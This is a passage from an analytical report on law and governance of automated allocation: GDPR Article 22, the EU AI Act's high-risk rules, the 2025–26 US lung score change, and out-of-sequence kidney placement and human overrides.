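The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it and refused almost everyone whose score was too low. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

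Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that this result rests on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The same software could therefore be making decisions in one office and giving advice in another. A home-care score is probably the decision if staff follow it in 98 cases out of 100, but probably not if they follow it in 60. The court set no threshold, so the outcome at 85 is unclear, but an agency still has to look at how its staff use the score.

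In organ ranking, the answer can also depend on the patient. A surgeon considers whether to accept an organ for the patient at the top of the list, but the ranking is arguably the whole decision for the patient in 200th place, who never gets the offer and whose case nobody considers.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objects that the European Commission wants to replace the article's general ban and make automated decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure. In October 2026, the member states agreed on their position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White,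 *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing article applies until a deal takes effect. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, loosened its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions based on health data.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on those who build and use systems it classes as "high-risk", but it does not forbid software to exercise discretion in allocating public services. High-risk systems include those that assess whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits, including healthcare, and those used for "emergency healthcare patient triage", in the wording reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 58* justifies this on the grounds that people who apply for such services usually depend on them and are in a weak position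 relative to the authorities.

The guidance in European Commission's *Essential Services* applies these categories to examples:

| Use | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Dividing limited hours of home care among people entitled to it | High-risk |
| Ordering patients in an emergency department, without clinical assessment | High-risk |
| Inviting people to cancer screening after checking their eligibility | High-risk |
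| Answering a case handler's legal questions about an application | High-risk |
| Giving a case handler facts, such as an applicant's age | Exempt as a narrow task, if the handler reviews the facts |
| Finding people who need preventive care | Outside the category, unless the results affect who gets it |

The Commission treats a system as high-risk if it materially influences the outcome, even when a person signs the decision. This covers much of what the Finnish law leaves out. A system like India's SAHELI, which chooses which mothers health workers phone, would probably count as high-risk if the calls were an essential public service, because it sets priorities as well as finding people in need.

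The Act may not cover simple formulas, however. It applies to AI systems, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Stanford's vaccine formula would probably have been exempt. A score that includes statistical predictions of survival is harder to classify.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article does not require a person to decide each case. A system that set its own balance between urgency and fairness could comply if someone were able to notice that balance and overrule it. Whether people manage to do this in practice is an empirical question.

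None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to apply to the systems in the table from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), days before the original deadline. Its recitals cite delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervisors as the reason. Software that counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, as with many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

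Systems for public authorities that are already in use by December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their designs change significantly before then. A health authority that started using an allocator in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. But Article 22 of the GDPR would apply from the first day if the system made decisions without human involvement.

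### Whether fixed weights remove discretion

Germany's Transplant Act requires organs to be allocated by medical rules, in particular according to the prospect of success and urgency, but doesn't specify how to weigh the two. The German Medical Association writes guidelines that fill this gap, and Eurotransplant applies them. Section 35a probably doesn't cover this arrangement, because Eurotransplant is a Dutch foundation and not a German authority. It could apply if a German authority used an organ score to rank the patients itself.

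In the earlier example, patient A is more urgent and patient B is likelier to benefit, so A ranks first only when the weight on urgency is above about 0.44. If the authority chose a weight of 0.5 under the Act's general wording, it would be using its own discretion or margin of assessment, so it could not fully automate the ranking. If a regulation fixed the weight at 0.5, A would rank first, and no official could lawfully change that. A computer could then issue the ranking, provided a law also permitted the automation.

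Discretion has therefore moved from the individual case to whoever wrote 0.5 into the regulation when 0.4 would have saved B. The regulation's author has to choose the figure in public, before knowing the patients, and can be made to defend it. German constitutional law adds a further check by requiring parliament itself to settle the questions most essential to people's basic rights. Critics have long argued that parliament left too many of these questions to the medical association.

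A regulation would also prevent officials from considering suffering that a survival score misses, such as a liver patient's severe itch, unless its drafters had thought of it. A clause for exceptional cases would restore some judgement, and a person would have to decide those cases.

The German and French rules treat different ways of setting the weights differently. This comparison leaves aside France's separate bar on health data:

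| How the weights are set | Full automation in Germany | Full automation in France |
|---|---|---|
| A regulation fixes them | Yes, if a law permits it | Yes |
| The agency fixes them under a statute that names only the aims | Probably not | Yes, if it can explain them |
| Statisticians refit them and an official approves | Doubtful, unless the regulation adopts the new figures | Yes |
| The system revises them itself | No | No |

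German law, like English law, expects an authority with discretion to consider whether an unusual case deserves different treatment. An agency in the second row would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that it had no discretion left because it had published its weights and had to treat everyone alike.

### For and against a ban

The best argument for banning automated discretion is that a ban forces someone to decide how much each factor should count. An agency that wants the savings from automation must first persuade a lawmaker to fix those weights. The group that revised the British liver score never stated how much it valued fairer access. A rule like Germany's would have required someone to put the score's weights into law before a computer could apply them on its own.

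A ban also protects the applicant's chance, granted by the legislature, to have an official judge their case. Lawmakers often grant discretion because they know they cannot foresee every case, and a fixed program handles unforeseen cases badly. This argument is weaker against language models, which can process a letter about circumstances nobody anticipated, but the model's output would then determine how much those circumstances count, without an official's judgment.

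Critics reply that a ban on automated discretionary decisions encourages agencies to seek cruder rules. Suppose three people need 4, 10 and 16 hours of home care a week, and the law requires the agency to assess each person's need. Nurses could do this well, but the agency has too few. A statistical model would be wrong by about two hours per person. Under a ban, the agency cannot let the model decide, so it asks the ministry for a regulation that gives everyone 10 hours. The computer may then make every award, but one person gets six hours too many and another gets six too few.

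A ban on automated discretionary decisions could plausibly lead agencies to replace discretion with cruder rules that can be automated. The fixed Dutch speeding fine, which ignores missing road signs, is an example of such a rule. But the Dutch had no such ban, so the savings from automation were enough to produce it. A ban would add to the existing pressure to simplify rules, though it is unclear by how much. The AI Act may add to it too, because a simple points table can avoid duties that would apply to a more accurate model.

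Crude rules have the advantage of being easier to challenge. A person who needs 16 hours can see that everyone gets 10 and can campaign against the rule with others in the same position, whereas someone to whom a model gives two hours too few may never find out. The objection is also weaker where only parliament can change the rule, because the agency cannot simplify it alone.

The reply is most convincing against the part of the German rule that covers margins of assessment. Estimating how much care someone needs takes judgement but does not involve choosing between aims, and a tested model may do it better than a flat rule. The reply is much less convincing against the ban on automating *Ermessen*, because a more accurate model cannot settle how much urgency should count against benefit if nobody has decided that.

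## How the US lung allocation score was changed in 2025 and 2026

The US transplant network's board can change the lung score by a vote, which makes the score much easier to change than one with weights fixed by regulation. On 20 November 2025 the board did so without first consulting the public and against the advice of its own lung committee. It wanted the organisations that place organs to follow the ranking, which some had been ignoring. The network's meeting summaries record much of the argument, so the case is useful for examining who should be able to change an allocator's objective, and on what evidence.

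### The score before the change

| Component | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival (urgency) | 25% | 23.61% |
| Outcome after transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Biology (blood type, immune sensitivity and height) | 15% | 14.17% |
| Patient access (children and past living donors) | 25% | 23.61% |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor hospital) | 10% | 15% |

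OPTN spent two years developing the first set of weights with nearly 200 clinicians, patients and administrators, according to a comment it published from the New York Cardiothoracic Transplant Consortium. The consortium says the lung committee kept the weight on placement efficiency low because simulations suggested this would prevent deaths among the sickest candidates.

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews studies of the early results. They found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival. But lungs travelled further, and organisations more often gave them to someone other than the next candidate on the match run, which the network calls allocation out of sequence. Candidates with blood type O were still at a disadvantage.

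OPTN's *Lung Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) shows that the committee was working to reduce that disadvantage in mid-October 2025. That month HRSA, the network's federal supervisor, reported that out-of-sequence allocation had risen since the score began. On 16 October the board told the committee to deal with logistics first. Starting with logistics made some sense, because extra points do little for a type O candidate if the organisation placing the lung skips that candidate on the list.

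### Why officials blamed the score

HRSA thought the new ranking had made lungs harder to place. According to OPTN's summary of the committee's 30 October meeting (OPTN, 2025), the first 25 candidates on a typical match run came from about eight hospitals before March 2023 and about 15 afterwards. Organisations departed from the list more often when many hospitals appeared near the top. The first hospital has an hour to reply and each later candidate adds 30 minutes, so reaching the 20th candidate can take more than ten hours, which may be longer than the donor's family or hospital can wait.

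HRSA also noted that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most, but not in the same way in the West, where it had changed little. This regional comparison is better evidence than a comparison of only the years before and after 2023.

Other facts do not fit this explanation well. Most departures happened near the top of the list, before anyone could have spent hours working down it. One HRSA official said this might be learned behaviour, and another suggested that organisations were steering lungs towards hospitals likely to accept them. Committee members noted that a few organisations accounted for most of the cases, although every organisation used the same score.

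Out-of-sequence allocation of lungs was also already falling before the weights changed. By the board's meeting on 20 November, it was approaching its level before the 2023 score (OPTN, 2025). Organisations may have become more careful because they knew HRSA was watching.

The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) argues that departures from the list increase whenever the network shares an organ more widely, as happened with livers and kidneys under different rules. If so, the composite score itself is not to blame. But this argument also partly supports the board's change, because the change reduced how widely hospitals share lungs.

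### What the simulations could and could not show

The first simulations kept the existing distance scale and gave it more weight. Lungs travelled shorter distances, but deaths on the waiting list were likely to rise, and type O candidates fell further behind candidates with other blood types. The committee replied that it opposed any change expected to increase deaths.

Its chair repeated this on 13 November, according to OPTN's (2025) summary of the meeting. Another attendee said that even a substantial increase in the weight would add only about two deaths per 100 patient-years of waiting. If 1,000 patients were waiting at any time, that would mean about 20 more deaths a year.

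On 17 November the committee considered three new distance scales. Each gave candidates most of the available points up to 400 nautical miles, then cut them steeply. OPTN (2025) gives the results in its summary of the meeting:

| Option | Share of distance points left at 1,000 nautical miles | Weight | Hospitals in the first 25 places (16 under the existing score) | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
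| 1 | 50% | 18% | 14 | Roughly stable |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 14 | Slightly higher, within the margin of error |
| 3, with full points up to 100 miles | 25% | 10% | 15 | Starting to rise |

All three options cut the median journey, then about 500 nautical miles, by roughly 100. Transplant rates for blood type O hardly changed. The shortest candidates and children did slightly worse, though option 2 affected children least. Deaths under option 2 rose by an amount within the margin of error. This is only mildly reassuring, because the rise could be chance or could be real but too small for the simulations to confirm.

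Nobody simulated whether the change would achieve its purpose of getting organisations to follow the ranking more often. One participant explained that this depends on unpredictable human behaviour. The committee used the number of hospitals near the top of the list as a substitute measure. That number had roughly doubled, from about 8 to 15 or 16, and the best options reduced it by two. Even if HRSA's explanation was right, the change would undo only about a quarter of the increase.

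The committee also ran out of time to test HRSA's suggestion of adjusting the urgency scale to offset any extra deaths. The researchers had only four days between meetings and did not simulate it. They could not report the effect on rural hospitals either, because they had not labelled hospitals as rural or urban.

Participants disagreed about whether the remaining errors made the predicted harm too high or too low. An HRSA official called the predicted rise in deaths partly speculative, since the data came from 2024, when about 15 percent of lungs were allocated out of sequence. A representative of the registry that analyses the network's data warned that counting only deaths could understate the harm, because patients who wait longer may be much sicker by the time they have surgery.

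### The votes

All twelve committee members who voted on 17 November wanted to leave the score unchanged while they monitored the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose option 2 and three abstained.

Three days later the board adopted option 2 as an emergency action, by 30 votes to 2. The change raised the weight of placement efficiency to 15 percent of the score and reduced the other weights proportionally. The board had to seek public comment within six months of the change taking effect. The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it after public comment.

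The resolution covered every organ allocation policy that gives weight to placement efficiency, not only the lung policy. It listed the new percentages but did not describe the new distance scale, which turned out to matter more than the percentages.

### How the change reorders candidates

Khan and Lewis are invented candidates for the same lung. Khan needs a transplant more urgently and is harder to match, while Lewis is closer to the donor. Their ratings run from 0 to 1, and the example keeps them fixed to show the effect of the weights alone.

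| Component | Khan | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Outcome after transplant | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Biology | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Patient access | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| **Score with the 2023 weights** | **40.5** | **40.0** |
| **Score with the 2026 weights** | **39.4** | **40.8** |

Under the 2023 weights, Khan's score is 25 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.7 + 15 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2, or 40.5, just enough to lead. Lewis goes ahead under the new weights. The top distance rating used to be worth 40 percent as much as the top urgency rating and is now worth 64 percent as much.

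In reality the ratings changed too, because the board replaced the formula that converts distance into points. These figures follow from the old and new formulas that OPTN published:

| Nautical miles from the donor | Points under the 2023 score | Points if only the weight had changed | Points under the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.83 | 14.75 | 14.70 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.65 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 10.77 | 3.75 |

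A candidate 50 miles away used to get 2.65 more points for distance than one 1,000 miles away. The larger weight alone would have increased that difference to about 4 points. With the new scale as well, the difference is almost 11 points.

That is enough to reverse the order of Hall and Ortiz, the two candidates described earlier. Hall led under the new score at 400 miles from the donor. At 1,000 miles, Hall would still lead under the 2023 score, by 34.26 to 31.05, and under the new weights with the old distance scale, by 36.34 to 34.79. Under the score that the board adopted, Ortiz would lead by 34.74 to 29.32. Most of the effect therefore comes from the new distance scale rather than the headline change from 10 to 15 percent. The committee's vice chair had worried that a steeper scale would push the system back towards the old one, which was based on circles drawn around the donor hospital.

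### The case for acting

The first reason HRSA officials gave the committee for the change was to comply with the 1984 transplant Act. They said allocation had to be orderly rather than arbitrary, and they regarded a score that people did not follow as a policy that needed fixing.

They also appealed to fairness towards the patients whom organisations had skipped. HRSA said that organisations had allocated one organ in five out of sequence the year before, apparently counting all types of organ, and that this had affected about 90 percent of patients on the waiting list. The harm was probably smaller than the second figure suggests, because one departure from the list can pass over dozens of people, most of whom would not have received that organ anyway. A committee member asked whether being skipped had raised anyone's risk of death, and requested data to weigh against the risks of the new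 policy.

The third reason was legal liability. The HRSA representative said the network had to divert money from patients to legal costs, and that the government could not tolerate a system that allowed or encouraged such liability.

The board could also argue that a slightly worse ranking is better than one that people ignore. Suppose the old score would prevent 100 deaths a year if everyone followed it, the new one would prevent 95, and lungs placed out of sequence prevent none. If organisations ignore the old score for 15 percent of lungs and the new one for 5 percent, the old score prevents 85 deaths and the new one about 90, so the board would be right to change it. But if organisations have already reduced how often they ignore the old score to 5 percent of lungs, it prevents 95 deaths, and replacing it would lead to about five more deaths a year.

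The disagreement therefore depended heavily on whether the recent fall in departures would last. Several committee members wanted three to six more months of data to find out. The board did not wait, but the change then took more than five months to come into force. If the network had prepared the software while the data came in, the board could have had most of that data without delaying the new score.

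The board may have voted with other organs in mind. Its members discussed how the decision would affect restarting the network's paused work on composite scores for those organs. ISHLT suspects that HRSA's concerns about those scores influenced the vote.

### What patients and clinicians objected to

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patients' charity, wrote to HRSA and the network in February with the support of 17 other groups. It asked when the public could comment, when the change would start, why the board had overridden its committee, and what evidence showed that out-of-sequence allocation was a significant problem for lungs. According to the foundation, the network confirmed receiving the letter but did not answer. The foundation sent it again in April through a formal complaints channel.

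ISHLT strongly opposed the change in June. It said the problem had essentially resolved itself before the vote, fewer lung donors than kidney or liver donors were affected, and nobody had shown that the distance weight was the cause. It also objected that the network had not completed modelling that the committee requested. Giving distance more weight may conflict with the federal rule's limits on allocating organs by where a patient is listed.

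Many objectors focused on the points that the board took from blood type, immune sensitivity and height, but those losses are small, at most 0.28 points each. The distance scale is likely to hurt the same patients much more. One example comes from a network for people with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that causes severe bleeding and, in some types, lung scarring. Patients often need platelet transfusions, which can leave them with antibodies against most donors. The few donors they can accept may be far away, and patients now get far fewer points for distant donors. The director of a tissue-matching laboratory commented that he could find no modelling of how the change would affect such highly sensitised patients.

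Shortly before the deadline, the Lung Transplant Foundation reported that nearly 350 people had sent comments through its website. The foundation offered them a template that took about a minute to complete, so the number is better evidence of a well-organised campaign than of 350 separate judgements. But transplant hospitals and procurement organisations also raised concerns in their own words. Infinite Legacy, a procurement organisation that would benefit from simpler placement, objected to giving efficiency more weight at the expense of urgency. It recommended recording how often hospitals accept a lung and then decline it at the last minute, which would directly address one suspected cause.

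### Since the new score took effect

The network was still implementing the change when it reported to the board in February 2026 (OPTN, 2026). The new score took effect on 7 May, and HRSA told members in its *May 2026 update* (2026) that the score would reduce logistical complexity and support compliance. The public comment period ran from 20 May to 3 July, according to the summary of the board's May meeting (OPTN, 2026). For part of that time, a fault on the website hid every comment posted after 22 May. A board member noticed, and the summary of the June meeting describes HRSA asking its contractors to fix it (OPTN, 2026).

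The network's plan for monitoring the score is fairly thorough. The committee is supposed to receive selected figures every month and a detailed report every three months, with results for blood type, height, immune sensitivity, urgency and distance. The plan also treats the nine months before the change as a separate period of "increased awareness", so analysts can try to distinguish the effect of the new score from that of HRSA's attention.

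In June, HRSA was still developing a dashboard to show out-of-sequence allocation for each organ. By early December 2026, the network did not appear to have published a decision on the comments, or any figures for deaths or travel distance under the new score. Without those figures, nobody outside the network can yet tell whether the simulations were right.

### How easily the change can be reversed

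Restoring the old weights would be simple. If the board does nothing, the emergency change expires around 7 May 2027 and the old weights return. The expiry clause is much better protection than a promise to review the policy, because those who want to keep the change have to win another vote.

The board would find it harder to know in time whether to reverse the change. On 17 November, a committee member asked whether the network could undo the change if it harmed a group of patients within two months, and was told it could. But two months is too short to detect most harm. If 100 patients normally die on the list each year, about 17 would die in two months, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by four. If the new score raised deaths by 20 percent, the expected number would be 20, which is within that range. Over a year, the rise from 100 to 120 would be about twice the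 usual variation, large enough to begin to distinguish from chance. By then, the extra 20 patients would have died and the rule would be about to expire.

Harm to a small group, such as short candidates with blood type O, would take longer still to detect. Commenters had even less evidence, because the comment period closed eight weeks after the new score took effect.

Frequent changes can also reduce compliance. One committee member noted that HRSA's own graphs showed compliance dipping temporarily whenever the network changed the policy for any organ, perhaps because people need time to adapt. A quick reversal could cause another dip and make both versions of the score harder to judge.

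### When an emergency power is justified

The board used the same emergency procedure again in June 2026, in circumstances better suited to it. A test done more than 14 days before donation had missed a living donor's recent HIV infection, and the donor passed the virus to the recipient. In another case, West Nile virus from a living donor killed the recipient. The board's committee on disease transmission recommended testing living donors for both viruses within seven days of surgery, instead of within 28 days for HIV and 14 for West Nile. Other committees had been consulted, and an ordinary comment period would have delayed the change into the West Nile season. The board approved both changes by 25 votes to 2, according to the meeting summary (OPTN, 2026).

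The lung decision had only one of these features, a large majority. The experts opposed it, the problem was shrinking, and the change did not start for 24 weeks. The eventual comment period lasted just over six weeks, so the board could have held one of that length before May and still started the change on the same day.

The resolution stated that an emergency action was "warranted and in the best interests of the OPTN and its members", but did not identify any harm that delay would cause. The members are mainly hospitals and procurement organisations, so the finding did not mention patients' interests. ISHLT has asked the OPTN to set clearer standards of evidence for such actions, and warns that the lung vote could otherwise become a precedent. A suitable standard would at least require the board to identify a harm that would grow during an ordinary consultation.

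### Who made the choice

The board was entitled to overrule its expert committee. The committee was the best judge of how the new score would affect lung patients, but the board, not the committee, has the authority to decide how much risk to accept for better compliance, and it had to consider the whole transplant system. Asking the committee for a fallback was also sensible, because it steered the board towards the option that simulations suggested would do the least harm to children.

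The board did not explain the decision well. The summary of its meeting records that the committee "unanimously expressed discomfort" and gives the count for the fallback vote, but omits the twelve votes for no change. The network later published a paper for comment, which said only that the committee had reviewed several options and the board had approved one. LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organisation whose executive director sits on the board, asked the board to explain why it had departed from the committee's recommendation.

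HRSA's role is less clear. Its officials told the committee in October that they would not dictate a policy, but that the committee had to address non-compliance soon. In February, an OPTN (2026) summary of the board's executive committee described the emergency action as a response to an HRSA directive. If that is accurate, the department did much to change the objective without issuing its own rule, which it would have had to publish and defend.

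Nobody stated how many extra deaths would be acceptable for a given improvement in compliance. The board could have said, for example, that it would restore the old score if deaths on the waiting list rose by more than 5 percent, or if out-of-sequence allocation did not fall below its November 2025 level. Its critics could then have argued about those numbers, and the monitoring reports could have shown whether either condition had been met.

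## Human override in individual cases

An override replaces what the system produced for one patient or one organ without changing the rule. By contrast, when the transplant network's board raised the weight on distance in the lung score, it changed the ranking for every patient. The usual argument for overrides is that a formula's designers cannot foresee everything, so someone closer to the case should be able to correct a bad result. That argument is good when the person has information the system lacks, but the person may also be in a hurry or stand to gain from a particular result.

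### Four forms of override

Suppose a match run for a donated kidney puts Park first, Reyes second and Stone fortieth.

Park's surgeon can refuse the kidney, perhaps because Park has a fever that week. Reyes then gets the offer, and Park stays on the waiting list. The refusal may be a mistake, but it would mostly harm Park, the surgeon's own patient.

A hospital can ask for an exception if it thinks the score misses something about its patient. If the reviewers agree, they raise the patient's priority, and the computer uses the new priority in later match runs. Some other patients move down the list, but they still receive offers in order.

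The organisation that places the kidney can also depart from the list. If Park's surgeon refuses the kidney and the organisation then turns to Stone's hospital, it passes over Reyes and 37 other people, who may never learn that the kidney existed.

Finally, an agency can require a person to approve every output before it takes effect, as in the off-switch game. The other forms of override begin when someone thinks the system's answer is wrong or unworkable. Approval is required even when nobody objects, so an official can comply for years without changing a single result.

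### How procurement organisations came to leave the list

American procurement organisations used to depart from the kidney list only in exceptional circumstances. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, describe two pressures that made departures common. The network changed its kidney rules in 2021, which complicated placing each organ, and regulators began to hold the organisations responsible for how many of the organs they recover are transplanted.

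An organisation departs from the ranked list by entering a bypass code for the patients it is skipping and offering the kidney to a hospital it expects to accept it. That hospital can then choose any of its own patients, whatever their rank. Each organisation decides for itself when to depart from the list.

Yu and colleagues examined the match runs of kidneys transplanted between 2020 and 2024. They counted 328 out-of-sequence kidneys in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 percent of that year's deceased-donor kidney transplants.

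The most informative cases in the data are 4,313 donors for whom the organisation placed one kidney by following the list and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from one donor are usually much alike, so the donor's age or health cannot easily explain the difference. In these pairs, the median position at which the organisation first skipped someone fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024. Among all out-of-sequence kidneys, it fell from 466 to 29.

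The change in behaviour was probably smaller than those positions suggest. The 2020 figure for the pairs is based on only 97 kidneys from 15 organisations, whereas the 2024 figure covers all 56 organisations then operating. Positions are also a poor measure of effort, because one hospital may have dozens of patients on a list and decline for all of them at once. The median number of hospitals offered the kidney before the first skip fell only from 14 to 10.

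### Whether leaving the list rescues kidneys

In its March 2025 reply to the government, OPTN called these departures from the ranked list an attempt to reduce waste in a system that was not equipped for increasingly complex donors. Bioethics Today's *Out of Sequence Offers* explains that a fixed ranking might need correcting because biopsy results and other hospitals' reasons for refusing an organ arrive only after the computer has ranked the patients. For example, a young donor's kidney may turn out to be damaged, but it is still offered first to young patients who can wait for a better one.

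The best evidence for the rescue claim comes from Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*. They trained a model on donors from 2022 and the first half of 2023 to predict whether all of a donor's recovered kidneys would go unused, then tested it on donors from the following six months. The predicted chance averaged 22 percent when organisations followed the list, 40 percent for donors with a kidney allocated out of sequence, and 72 percent for donors whose kidneys went unused. Organisations therefore tended to leave the list for kidneys that were harder to place.

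The model was trained on data from a period when organisations were already departing from the list, so it cannot be used to estimate what would have happened if they had followed it. The 40 percent is therefore not the share of kidneys that the organisations rescued.

The kidney pairs provide evidence against the rescue claim. If an organisation feared that nobody would take the second kidney, it could have tried the hospital that had just accepted the first. In 2024, only 14.8 percent of second kidneys went there. Over the whole period, second kidneys that went elsewhere travelled a median of 171 nautical miles, against 99 for those that went to the same hospital. Hospitals that declined before an early departure cited problems with the kidney or donor less often, and reasons to do with their own patient more often, than hospitals that declined before a late one. Reasons to do with one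 hospital's patient would not make the kidney harder to place with someone else.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice, and that the national data do not record damage to one kidney of a pair. Anatomy may also have mattered. Right kidneys have a shorter vein and are harder to implant. In the paper's figures, they made up 58 percent of the out-of-sequence kidneys in these pairs, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the side had made no difference.

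Most of the evidence on discards is weak, although discards should settle whether departures from the allocation sequence rescue kidneys. AOPO's *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025), from the procurement organisations' trade association, reports that 9,266 recovered kidneys went unused in 2024 and that non-use had risen 83 percent in five years. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* argues against the rescue claim because non-use and departures rose together. However, a growing number of donors with poor kidneys would increase both, even if every departure saved a kidney.

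Comparing organisations is more useful. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan*, cites a study which found that the organisations that most increased their departures from the list between 2020 and 2023 did no better on discards than the rest. This suggests that the departures did not save large numbers of kidneys from being discarded. They may still have saved some, because the organisations with the hardest kidneys to place may also have had the most reason to leave the list.

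Many of the kidneys placed out of sequence were also of good quality. The US grades donor kidneys from 0 to 100 on the Kidney Donor Profile Index, and those with lower scores should last longer. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports that 41 percent of the out-of-sequence kidneys scored below 50. Some of these may have had faults that the index misses, but it is unlikely that so many good kidneys were about to be discarded.

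### Who received the kidneys and who was passed over

The two kidneys in each pair went to rather different people:

| | Kidney placed by following the list | Kidney placed by leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median position on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median years on dialysis, if the recipient had started it | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipients who had not yet started dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
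| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Female recipients | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Median hours the kidney spent in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |

These differences are troubling, but they overstate the effect of the departures. Waiting time largely determines a patient's place on the kidney list, so the people near the top have usually spent longer on dialysis. If an organisation had worked down the list for the second kidney, it would also have reached people who had waited less. The right comparison is with the next patient on the list who would have accepted the kidney, but nobody knows who that was.

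After adjusting for differences between recipients, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in patient or kidney survival between those who received the first kidney and those who received the second. This is reassuring about the recipients' safety but has little bearing on whether the organisation should have departed from the list's order, because a kidney that works well in the 462nd person might have worked equally well in the 29th.

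When a kidney is placed out of sequence, a skipped hospital may not know that it was available, so it cannot object on its patients' behalf. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found that a limited number of hospitals performed a third of all out-of-sequence transplants. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on whether their hospital had a reputation for accepting kidneys, which is not a factor in the published formula.

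### The government's directive and what followed

On 21 February 2025, HRSA gave the network until the end of March to produce clearer rules on what counts as an offer, a plan to make members comply, public information about authorised experiments with faster placement, and a tool showing how often organisations skip patients. HRSA had learned that staff were making some offers by text message and personal phone, outside the system that records offers.

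The directive also rejected the organisations' main legal defence, which relied on federal rules that allow departures from the usual procedure to avoid wasting an organ. HRSA interprets these rules as applying only to transplant hospitals, which may depart from the procedure when an organ has arrived and the intended patient cannot receive it. The hospital must also show that this particular organ would otherwise have been wasted, rather than cite a general concern about waste.

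HRSA's reading creates a problem when a kidney may spoil before a hospital accepts it. Suppose a kidney has been on ice for 18 hours, twelve hospitals have declined it, and the next hospital likely to accept is 300 places down the list. The organisation must still make offers in order, so an official who thinks the kidney will spoil cannot lawfully skip to that hospital.

The network wanted to set a threshold above which it would investigate an organisation's use of the vague bypass code "Other". Lynch, who headed HRSA's transplant branch, replied that there should be "no acceptable threshold for non-compliance". But he conceded that there were too many departures to review one at a time, and HRSA had already told the network to look for patterns in each organisation's record. Overrides that people can justify only by the circumstances of each case are hard to supervise when there are thousands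 of them.

In August 2025, HHS launched a public dashboard of possible departures from the organ allocation sequence. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, 15.2 percent of allocations across all organs in June 2025 were out of sequence, compared with 19 percent of transplants in 2024. By April 2026, OPTN's board had heard that departures had fallen since 2025 and that closer oversight had changed behaviour.

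*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) provides the first full comparison of the year to October 2024 with the year after it. The out-of-sequence share of kidney transplants fell from 20.2 to 16.8 percent. Over the same period, the number of recovered kidneys that went unused fell from 9,083 to 8,047, and the share transplanted rose from about 70 to 72 percent. If departures from the sequence had been saving many kidneys from discard, the number unused should have risen.

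This is the strongest evidence against large-scale rescue, but it is not conclusive. On 31 October 2024, the day the second year began, the network changed how it calculates the donor index. Organisations also recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys, and may have stopped recovering some that nobody would have wanted.

Departures from the list became less common for every group of kidneys except those of the lowest quality, which score above 85 on the index. In that group, organisations left the list 705 times in each year, or for about 30 percent of transplants. They seem to have given up the departures that were hardest to defend and kept those most likely to be rescues.

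Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, agreed that future policy should include a threshold, a required justification and some oversight. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the same study, said in the interview that there was very little debate that some rescue pathway is needed.

A working group of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) drafted a pathway for kidneys that are hard to place, with eligibility thresholds and time limits, and OPTN's board discussed it in January 2026. Several hospitals could assess such a kidney at the same time, but the one with the highest-ranked patient would still get it. This would save time without letting the organ procurement organisation pick the hospital. In April, parts of the wider reform were still in development or on hold.

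Guan and colleagues' model could help decide when a kidney enters such a pathway. Given two donors, only one of whose kidneys were used, it correctly identifies the donor whose kidneys went unused about 90 percent of the time, using information available by recovery. A version that used biopsy results three hours later but ignored refusals was right 88 percent of the time. One of the most useful inputs was the number of hospitals that had each declined for more than five patients at once. The system would still rely on surgeons' judgement, but it would combine many surgeons' refusals instead of depending on one coordinator's guess.

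### Exceptions that other doctors review

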